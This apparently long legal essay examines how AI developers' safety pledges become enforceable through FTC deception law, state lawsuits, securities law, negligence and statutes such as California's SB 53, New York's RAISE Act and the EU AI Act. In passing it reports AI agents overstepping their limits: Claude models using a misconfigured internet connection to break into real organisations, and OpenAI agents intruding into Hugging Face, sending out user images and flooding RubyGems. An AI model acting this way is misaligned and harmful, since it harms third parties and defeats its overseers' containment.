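| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches the Critical threshold | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal group; the board may reverse | OpenAI writes the standard that ends the halt | Leadership decides; yearly review, but no required notice | A real promise, limited mainly by honesty |
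| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Broad deployment of a model | Obtain internal approval of a safety case | An internal governance body | The body may accept a weak safety case | Google continues to develop the text | A real promise about procedure |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough | Stop development | Meta | A rival's model may already enable the same scenario | Meta replaced the text in April 2026 | A real but narrow promise |
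| xAI, August 2025 | A model lies more than 50% of the time on MASK | Do not release it | A published test, but xAI decides which models it covers | xAI "may utilize" its thresholds | xAI "plans to continuously review and adjust" the text | A clear limit that may be optional |

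## How regulators and courts treat safety statements outside contract law

A member of the public who sued for breach of contract over a developer's testing pledge would probably lose, because she gave nothing in return for it. The pledge could still create liability in other ways. If the developer falsely tells customers that outside experts test every model, that statement can be unlawful even if nobody bargained for it. The main issue under consumer and investor law is whether the company was likely to mislead someone, and in negligence it is whether the company's carelessness caused harm.

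A company can be liable for a promise that is illusory under contract law. A developer that writes, "We will have outside experts test each new model unless we decide not to," has no contractual duty to test anything. But if it has already decided never to have its models tested, it may be misleading customers who take the sentence to mean that it usually does.

### What makes a statement deceptive

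Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers buy or do.

Suppose the developer's sales page says, "Outside experts test every model before release," but nobody outside the company tested the latest one. The sentence is a representation, and a reasonable customer would believe it. The FTC presumes that express claims and safety claims are material. It would not have to prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone, or that a particular customer had read the page and lost money. The airline passengers who sued over privacy policies failed on both reliance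 on the text and financial loss.

A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. For example, a developer that advertises a model as unable to help anyone make a biological weapon must have good evidence for this before the advertisement runs.

How regulators and courts treat a safety statement depends largely on where the company makes it. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses tests in which Anthropic's prompt told its model Claude that it had no internet access. The test machines had been misconfigured and were online, and three Claude models used the connection to get into the systems of three real organisations. Brinsa points out that a prompt written for a model is not advertising. But a company might be advertising if it tells a business in a sales presentation that its AI agents will run in contained environments,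 and the FTC could then check claims such as "sandboxed" and "monitored".

The FTC can also act against an unfair practice when nobody has said anything false. It must show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid it, and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. General anxiety about advanced AI would not qualify as substantial injury, but according to Brinsa, the agency has long held that a significant risk of concrete harm can.

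### Broken privacy promises

The FTC has used these powers for more than two decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies. The case closest to a rewritten safety policy is *Gateway Learning* (2004), against the seller of the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programmes.

Gateway Learning had told customers that it would not sell, rent or lend their personal information without their consent. In 2003 it began renting that information to marketers, including the age ranges and gender of customers' children. It then revised its privacy policy to allow this and applied the new version to information it had collected under the old one. It had also promised to notify customers of such changes on its website or by email, but it only posted the revised policy.

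The FTC accused Gateway of deceiving customers by saying it would not share their information and by promising a notice that it did not give. It also alleged that applying the new policy to information Gateway had already collected was unfair. Gateway settled, gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting out the information, and agreed not to apply future policy changes retroactively without customers' consent.

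Gateway did not admit breaking the law, and no court ruled on the FTC's theory, so the case is weaker authority than a judgment. But the agency used the theory again in 2011, when it accused Facebook of unfairly changing its settings so that information users had chosen to keep private became public. Facebook settled that case too, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating the resulting order.

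These cases partly fill a gap left by contract law. Someone who has only read a policy online cannot use contract law to stop the company from replacing it. But if she gave the company something under the old policy, then under the FTC's approach the company may have to keep applying the old terms to what she gave.

This helps most when the promise is about the customer's own information. If a developer promised to store customers' conversations under a stated level of security, then lowered that level for conversations it already held, the FTC could make almost the same case as it did against Gateway. The case would be harder to make if the developer dropped a promise to test future models, because customers gave it nothing to keep under that promise and can usually cancel when they learn of the change. The FTC might still argue that customers who had paid for a year in advance could not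 reasonably avoid the change, but it would have to identify a substantial injury.

A company that openly drops a commitment has not necessarily deceived anyone. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it replaced the pause commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. A customer who subscribed in March could hardly claim that the old wording had misled her. To bring a case about the earlier period, the FTC would need evidence that Anthropic was not following the policy, or did not intend to follow it, while it was in force.

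### Does hedged wording protect a company?

A qualification can make a statement true. A company that tests nine out of ten models can accurately say it tests "most models", but not "every model". But the FTC judges the overall impression a company gives, and under its 1983 statement, accurate details in the text may not correct a false headline. If reasonable consumers could understand a claim in two ways and one is false, the company can be liable for the false one.

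The FTC's lawsuit against the hotel group Wyndham tested how much protection a hedge gives. Wyndham told guests that it used "industry standard practices" to protect their personal information, but also that it made commercially reasonable efforts and that security could not be guaranteed. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and stole the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had failed to take basic precautions such as using firewalls and strong passwords.

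In 2014 a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the deception claim against Wyndham. The company had warned that no system is perfectly secure, but that did not answer the accusation that its own security fell far below what it had described. The parties settled the next year, so no court decided whether Wyndham had deceived its guests. Still, the ruling suggests that a company cannot protect itself by warning that its efforts might fail if it is not making those efforts.

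AI companies combine assurance and caution in similar ways. A customer who reads the word "ensure" on Google DeepMind's website, for example, may never open the more cautious framework behind it. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, which could mean that it has met them all and is improving further, or that it has met only some. A company that has not met a commitment customers care about would be safer identifying that commitment.

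Readers can also remember a commitment and overlook its qualifications. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Anthropic's policy, recounts that a longtime critic had heard from employees more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". But according to the commentary, Anthropic had reserved the right from the start to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. A regulator could use the employees' remarks as evidence of how people understood the policy. Anthropic could reply that the remarks are not advertisements, and that the reservation was plainly stated in a document written mainly for specialists. This reply has some merit because the FTC considers which audience a company is addressing.

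The table applies the test to several versions of the testing claim on a developer's sales page. The middle column is a judgment about ordinary readers, and a regulator might need a survey to support it.

| Statement | What a reasonable customer would probably believe | What would make it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| "Outside experts test every new model before release." | Every model on sale has had an outside test | Selling a model without one |
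| "We make reasonable efforts to have outside experts test every new model." | The company seriously tries to arrange tests | Having approached no testers |
| "We aim to have outside experts test every new model." | The company has this goal and is acting on it | Having abandoned the goal |
| "Outside experts test every new model unless we decide otherwise." | Tests are normal and exceptions are rare | Usually deciding otherwise |
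| "We take safety extremely seriously." | Very little | Probably nothing, unless other statements make it more specific |

The phrase "we aim to" usually creates no obligation in a contract, but it can still be a false statement in an advertisement. A commitment that leaves performance to the company's sole discretion also creates more risk for the company in advertising than in contract law. A hedge protects a company best when it is as prominent as the claim it qualifies and tells customers what the company actually does.

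### The FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The companies had signed the Joint Commitment the day before, as Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*. The agency had opened the investigation in the summer, so it was not a response to the signing. According to Brinsa, officials said it began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

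The FTC Act is the legal basis for the FTC's probe of OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) summarises reports that officials were looking into unfair or deceptive acts and planned to request information from METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. METR's records could help the FTC compare what a company told the public with what an outsider found.

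The FTC sent its first known demands on 14 October. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each received more than 50 pages of requests for documents about security incidents and safeguards. These civil investigative demands work like subpoenas and help the agency gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. The FTC also requested marketing materials and documents about privacy policies. In a deception case, it would need the marketing materials to identify what the companies told their customers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency had confirmed it was looking for possible consumer protection violations.

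On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said people at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them, Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

By early December the FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. It had not said which products or statements it was examining, or whether it was preparing a deception case, an unfairness case or both.

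Consumer law fits some of the known incidents better than others. Brinsa describes OpenAI's disclosure on 25 September that its agents had sent data from internal systems to outside websites. The data included 53 images uploaded by ChatGPT users who had not opted out of having their data used for training. Those users are consumers, and the FTC could compare what happened to their images with what OpenAI had told them about privacy. The intrusion into Hugging Face harmed another company, so to treat it as deception, the FTC would need to find a claim OpenAI had made to its customers, such as one about how it contains its models, that the intrusion showed to be false.

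### Is existing law enough?

Vice President JD Vance said on the day of the White House signing that companies "have to build products that are safe and good for American consumers". He pointed to existing laws and suggested that the Justice Department and the FTC could act if companies fell short, according to Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026). A few days earlier, FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson had warned that established companies can use new regulation to shut out competitors.

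Existing law gives voluntary commitments some force. The FTC can act on a false claim about a dangerous model even if Congress has not defined what makes a model dangerous. It can also demand internal records that would show whether a company had judged a model honestly. An outsider with a contract claim would get those records only after starting a lawsuit.

Deception law does not require a company to make any safety promises. A developer that runs no tests and says nothing about testing may therefore escape liability for deception, even though one that promises ten tests and runs nine may be liable. The FTC could use its unfairness power against the developer that ran no tests, but it would have to prove that injury was likely, which is hard for a catastrophe that has not happened.

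The FTC's remedies are also limited. It can order a company to stop a practice, but it can usually seek civil penalties only if the company has broken an earlier order or a specific rule. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's main method of getting money back for consumers, leaving it with a slower one. Members of the public cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they depend on an agency whose presidentially appointed leaders may choose targets for political reasons. Anthropic, which is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, warned investors that it expected to face more government scrutiny than its competitors.

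### The states sue OpenAI

State attorneys general can sue under their own states' consumer protection laws without the FTC's permission. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June.

The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Deception is central to the case. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said that OpenAI "claims ChatGPT is safe" while it encourages people to hurt themselves and others. The states' accusations also cover what they call "cyberhacking agents", according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

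OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for different age groups and that "no system can be perfect". Wyndham made much the same argument about security. That argument is a good response to an accusation that OpenAI promised perfection, but a weak one if a state can show that the company knew of a common failure and told parents something different.

These lawsuits concern what OpenAI told ordinary users about a product, which makes them easier than a case about its Preparedness Framework. A parent choosing a chatbot for a teenager cares whether it is safe, but few parents have read the conditions under which OpenAI would halt development of a model. A state could still use the framework as evidence, for example to show that the company had identified a danger it did not mention in its advertising.

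The states may also have stronger remedies than the FTC. Many state laws allow penalties for each violation, and similar consumer protection claims won $942 million from Meta. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI misled anyone.

### When investors cannot rely on a safety statement

Investors can sue over false statements that affected the value of their shares. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something material and that they lost money as a result.

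Many such claims fail because the statement was puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In *Singh v. Cigna Corp.* (2019), shareholders sued a health insurer that had stressed the importance of integrity in its code of ethics and told investors it had established policies and procedures to comply with the rules for Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. In 2016 regulators found serious failures and barred the company from enrolling new Medicare customers, and its share price fell.

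The federal appeals court in New York upheld the dismissal of the claim, holding that investors could not reasonably rely on "banal and vague corporate statements" about following the law. Cigna had also described the Medicare rules as complicated and changing, which suggested caution about its compliance. A company does not commit securities fraud merely by saying it values the rules and then breaking them.

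Investors' lawsuits have done better when a company made factual claims that investors could rely on. Massey Energy, a coal producer, repeatedly told investors that its mines were safer than the industry average and published an accident rate to support this. An explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in April 2010. Shareholders alleged that the published rate was too low and that the company had ignored serious hazards. A federal court in West Virginia let the case proceed in 2012, and it later settled for $265 million.

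"We are committed to developing AI responsibly" is a vague statement, like Cigna's code of ethics. A specific claim such as "Our filters blocked 95% of attempts to obtain help with biological weapons" is closer to Massey's accident rate, and an investor could sue if the company knew the figure was wrong. Companies that are careful about liability therefore have a reason to prefer vague statements, which contract courts are also less likely to enforce.

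### Forecasts and the exception for new shares

Safety commitments often concern the future, and federal law gives many companies special protection for statements about their plans and expectations. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally cannot sue over such a statement if the company identified it as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without such warnings, investors must prove that the company actually knew the statement was false.

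Congress excluded initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company first sells its shares to the public. The usual justification is that a company new to the market has not published years of regular reports, so investors have little to compare its forecasts with. It also has a strong incentive to be optimistic, because it is selling the shares itself.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors who buy in an IPO can usually recover their losses from the company if its registration statement, the document it files before selling shares, contains a material falsehood. They usually do not have to prove that the company intended to deceive them or that they read the false statement.

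Warnings still help a company in an IPO, because courts developed a similar protection before Congress acted. In 1993, a federal appeals court ruled against investors who had bought bonds to finance Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. The issuers had stated in the prospectus that they believed the casino would earn enough to repay its debt, but the casino did not earn enough. The court ruled against the bondholders because the prospectus described the particular risks so fully that no reasonable investor could have relied on the stated belief alone.

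A company cannot avoid liability just by adding "we believe" to a statement. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead investors if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. If a developer wrote, "We believe our models pose a low risk of catastrophe," investors would expect it to have seriously assessed that risk. The sentence could mislead them if it had not, or if its own safety team had concluded the opposite.

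### Anthropic's prospectus

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic made public its plan to sell shares. The company mentions its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility" on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A court following *Singh* would probably consider these words, taken alone, too general to support a claim.

The facts about Anthropic's legal structure are much more definite than its safety statements. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and with a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, while a company organised by the founders will have 50.1% of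 the votes on most other matters that go to shareholders. If any part of this description were untrue, investors could point to a specific false statement.

Directors must balance these interests, but the duty is hard to enforce. Delaware law gives directors wide latitude if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance. Members of the public cannot sue, even though the company's stated purpose refers to humanity. The public also cannot rely on the trust to have the last word. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a general governance body than one dedicated to AI safety.

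Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, thinks investors should test whether the authority to stop a release would survive a missed revenue target. The filing can show who holds that authority, but not how they would use it when the company is short of money.

Anthropic uses much stronger language in its warnings. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warned that AI systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention", and that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned may decline as they learn to conceal their behaviour. A catastrophe might cause more damage than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, could cover.

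None of these warnings commits Anthropic to do anything. Their legal purpose is to make it harder for investors to claim later that they weren't warned. Anthropic could still be liable if it presented something that had already happened as a mere possibility. Facebook's shareholders made that argument after the company warned that outsiders might misuse its data, when it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed part of their case to continue. That argument would be harder to make about the Claude models that got into other organisations' systems, because Anthropic had disclosed those incidents in July.

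Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators but will not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced its pretraining delay without waiting for its competitors. The delay was more cautious than the plan he had described, but investors might also want to know about it before buying shares.

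Securities law protects investors' money, so a company can get into trouble for being either more or less careful than its prospectus suggested. If a company expects to give up revenue to keep a safety commitment, that expectation may be material, and the company should warn investors about the lost revenue. Checking for such a warning can therefore help outsiders judge the commitment.

### Published practices as evidence in negligence cases

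People harmed by an AI system may also sue the company for negligence, whether or not they read its safety policy. They must show that the company owed them a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused their injury. A published safety practice can help them show what reasonable care would have involved.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because American courts judge a company by reasonable practice and not just by what its industry usually does. They cite a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges and cargo in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so they missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court held that these owners should have, since a radio cost little compared with the cargo.

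An AI company that skipped a test could not defend itself simply by showing that its competitors skipped it too. If the company had published a plan to run the test, the plan would suggest that it knew of the danger and considered the test practical. A person injured by the company's model would still have to prove that the test would have revealed the problem and that the company would then have prevented the harm.

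The objection is that this punishes companies for candour, since opponents can quote a demanding published standard but have nothing to quote from a competitor that stayed silent. Minnesota's highest court made this point in 1898 in *Fonda v. St. Paul City Railway*, when it excluded a streetcar company's own safety rules from evidence. It reasoned that admitting them would leave a business worse off the more careful its rules were.

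New York's courts take a middle position. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), the state's highest court held that breaking an internal rule does not by itself make a company negligent, and that the violation is not even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. This answers most of the objection, because a company can set itself an unusually high standard without making it a legal duty. The test is difficult to apply to AI, where there is little settled practice. A court would have to decide whether outside testing for biological-weapons risk is an unusual precaution or the least that a careful developer should do. Several leading developers have promised such testing, which would support the second view.

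## Laws that make companies keep to their published frameworks

A legislature can oblige a company to keep its safety promises by requiring it to publish a safety framework and follow it. The duty comes from the statute, so an enforcer does not have to show that the company received something in return or made its promise to a particular person. The enforcer needs only the published text and evidence that the company did not follow it.

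California was the first American state to make AI companies keep to their published frameworks for catastrophic risks. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes the state's law as an attempt to convert "years of voluntary corporate commitments into public accountability". New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws. The European Union combines a voluntary code with binding safety duties.

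### What California requires

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes fine-tuning and other later training. The act requires a framework only from large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

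The law's text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The woman's contract claim over the skipped test for biological-weapons risk would probably fail, but if the developer had put its testing pledge in its SB 53 framework, skipping the test would break the law even if nobody had read the pledge or lost money. She still could not claim the penalty herself, because only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

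The framework must address catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

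SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. After making a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not have to give advance notice or get anyone else's consent, so developers can amend their frameworks almost as freely under SB 53 as under their own documents.

In the earlier example, a developer dropped its testing promise on 9 June and released an untested model the next day. SB 53 would give it until 9 July to publish the new text. But it could not hide the missing test for that long, because by the day of release it would have to publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. The statute does not settle whether the old framework still applied on 10 June, but the attorney general might argue that it did, because it was the only version the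 public could see.

SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. The law makes an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A manager who sincerely announced that a model had passed its outside test, without ever looking at the results, would meet the good-faith condition but not the reasonableness condition.

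### A million dollars in eight minutes

The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation, according to the statutory text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

The penalty section does not explain how to count violations. If releasing an untested model counts once, the developer could be fined up to $1 million. If each day on the market counts separately, 90 days would cost up to $90 million, about half a percent of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. A company that expected to gain several weeks on its competitors could easily afford either amount. It might worry more about a public lawsuit in which the state could demand its internal records.

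Employees have stronger rights under the law than the public does. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employees need reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and failing to follow its own framework counts as a violation.

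Suppose a researcher with this job reports that the developer skipped a test required by its framework, and the developer dismisses her. She can sue without showing that a staff handbook formed part of her contract. If she proves that her report contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The court can also order the developer to pay her legal fees.

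### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley.

The amendment brought the act close to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. New York also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorney general can seek these penalties if a developer fails to follow its own framework, but members of the public cannot sue under the act.

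New York requires somewhat more in the framework itself than California does. In California, a developer must describe how it "approaches" each required topic, while under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

New York will also have an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the act, and large developers will fund it. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with that office. The statement mostly covers ownership and contact details and includes little about safety, but the act will at least have staff assigned to administer it.

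### The European Code of Practice

Unlike the two state laws, the EU's AI Act imposes safety duties regardless of what a company has written. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the act calls models "with systemic risk", must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

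The Code's safety chapter requires each signatory to have a Safety and Security Framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the framework must describe who is responsible for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The company must also give these people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's disbanded safety team reportedly struggled to get the computing power that the company had publicly promised it.

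The Code is not law, even for companies that sign it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes it as a voluntary instrument that companies can follow to demonstrate compliance with the act. The Commission has said that it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and that they can expect "increased trust". A company that doesn't sign has the same duties under the act, but must show in some other way that it has met them. A signatory that ignores the Code has not necessarily broken the act, but it loses the easiest way to show that it complied.

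On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, notes that models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period. For other models, the office can demand information, examine the model and order corrective measures. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the office can restrict a model's sale and fine a company just for withholding information or blocking an evaluation.

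The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $67 billion a year. At that rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, some 2,000 times the most that California could seek for one violation.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable in December 2026? | Yes | No, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, with a transition period for older models |
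| What the company must follow | Its own framework | Its own framework | The AI Act, which it can satisfy by following the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new state office | The Commission's AI Office |

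### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have publicly sought a penalty under SB 53. The law has been in effect for less than a year, so this is weak evidence about whether companies are complying.

The EU has moved faster, though it has mostly asked questions. The European Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice". Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler adds that the office now expects companies to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters another way.

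OpenAI and Anthropic received requests too. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Under a purely voluntary pledge, the matter would have ended there. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

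Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. Some argue that its research exemption includes testing. The act also applies mainly to models placed on the EU market, and OpenAI says the internal model chiefly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was "not intended for public release". The Institute for Law & AI replies that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part, and that this could bring the whole incident within the act. If the AI Office loses this argument, companies will have few duties under European law during testing, when several of the worst known incidents have happened.

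### Can a company write itself an easy framework?

A company that must follow its own framework has a reason to write one that is easy to comply with. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research organisation, notes that SB 53 does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain.

The law specifies ten topics that a framework must cover, and a developer that leaves one out can face a penalty for failing to publish a compliant document. The developer must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks it finds, reviews its safeguards before release or extensive internal use, and uses outside evaluators. It must also describe how it protects unreleased model weights, responds to critical safety incidents, and manages the risks of using its models internally. The remaining topics are its use of recognised standards, its procedure for updating the framework,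 and its internal governance.

Some of these topics are hard to address with empty words. A developer could hardly describe how it defines and assesses its thresholds if it had none. But it could set them very high or word them vaguely, as the companies that signed the Seoul commitments could.

SB 53 gives developers even more discretion over outside evaluators. A developer might write, "We decide case by case whether outside experts should test a model." This sentence describes an approach, so it probably satisfies SB 53, but the developer could follow it and still decide against a test every time. In a contract, it would be an illusory promise of outside testing. A statutory duty to comply with it does not help, because no decision the developer makes about testing would violate it.

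The same developer would take a greater risk in New York. The attorney general could argue that a description "in detail" has to explain who decides and on what grounds. Once the developer wrote down those grounds, it would have to apply them. But it could still choose lenient grounds, because the act requires detail and sets no minimum level of safety.

European law restricts this tactic most. A company that wrote the case-by-case sentence into its framework would still have to assess and reduce systemic risks under the AI Act. Under the Code, readers should also interpret its terms by their purpose, with a focus on assessing and reducing systemic risk. A regulator can therefore reject a reading that leaves a commitment with no effect. The Australian judge in *Evans* felt unable to do this for the car warranty.

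SB 53 requires developers to carry out the definite commitments they publish, so Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the law "merely provides disclosure of intent". The criticism is accurate for a framework that contains only intentions, and California lets developers write much of a framework that way.

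The law's defenders see this flexibility as a strength. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but that waiting leaves society exposed to serious risks. They say SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and gives governments evidence for better laws later. They list how detailed frameworks should be among the choices California makes as it implements the law.

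Their argument justifies letting companies choose their own methods, because a test that is useful this year may be useless next year. It is a weaker reason for letting companies avoid choosing any method. A legislature could require every developer to name a threshold and say what it will do when a model crosses it, without setting the threshold or the response in the statute.

### Who checks?

Even a precise framework has little effect if nobody knows that the company has departed from it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that an earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent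 audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement.

Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore obtain the redacted text, though outsiders may never learn enough to ask for an investigation.

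*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. Under SB 53, a developer that loses control of a model must report it as a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. OpenAI did tell the European AI Office about the attack, but the Institute for Law & AI says the company did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a software registry.

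The computing threshold could create another gap. SB 53's framework duty covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the institute expects more efficient training to produce models that outperform today's best with less computing than that. A developer would not have to apply its framework to such a model, even if it were dangerous.

California is already considering changes. The governor's Executive Order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend amendments, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control of the kind seen at Hugging Face. The Institute for Law & AI wants the state to be able to demand records and testimony and examine the systems involved. SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of covered models and developers.

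### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major technology company to release such a plan. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic calls this document its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulations. It adds that the Responsible Scaling Policy "remains our voluntary safety policy" and may exceed or differ from the legal requirements.

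The two documents also cover different risks. The compliance framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. SB 53 does not mention manipulation, but the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists it among the risks that providers must address, so Anthropic probably had European law in mind as well. The voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research.

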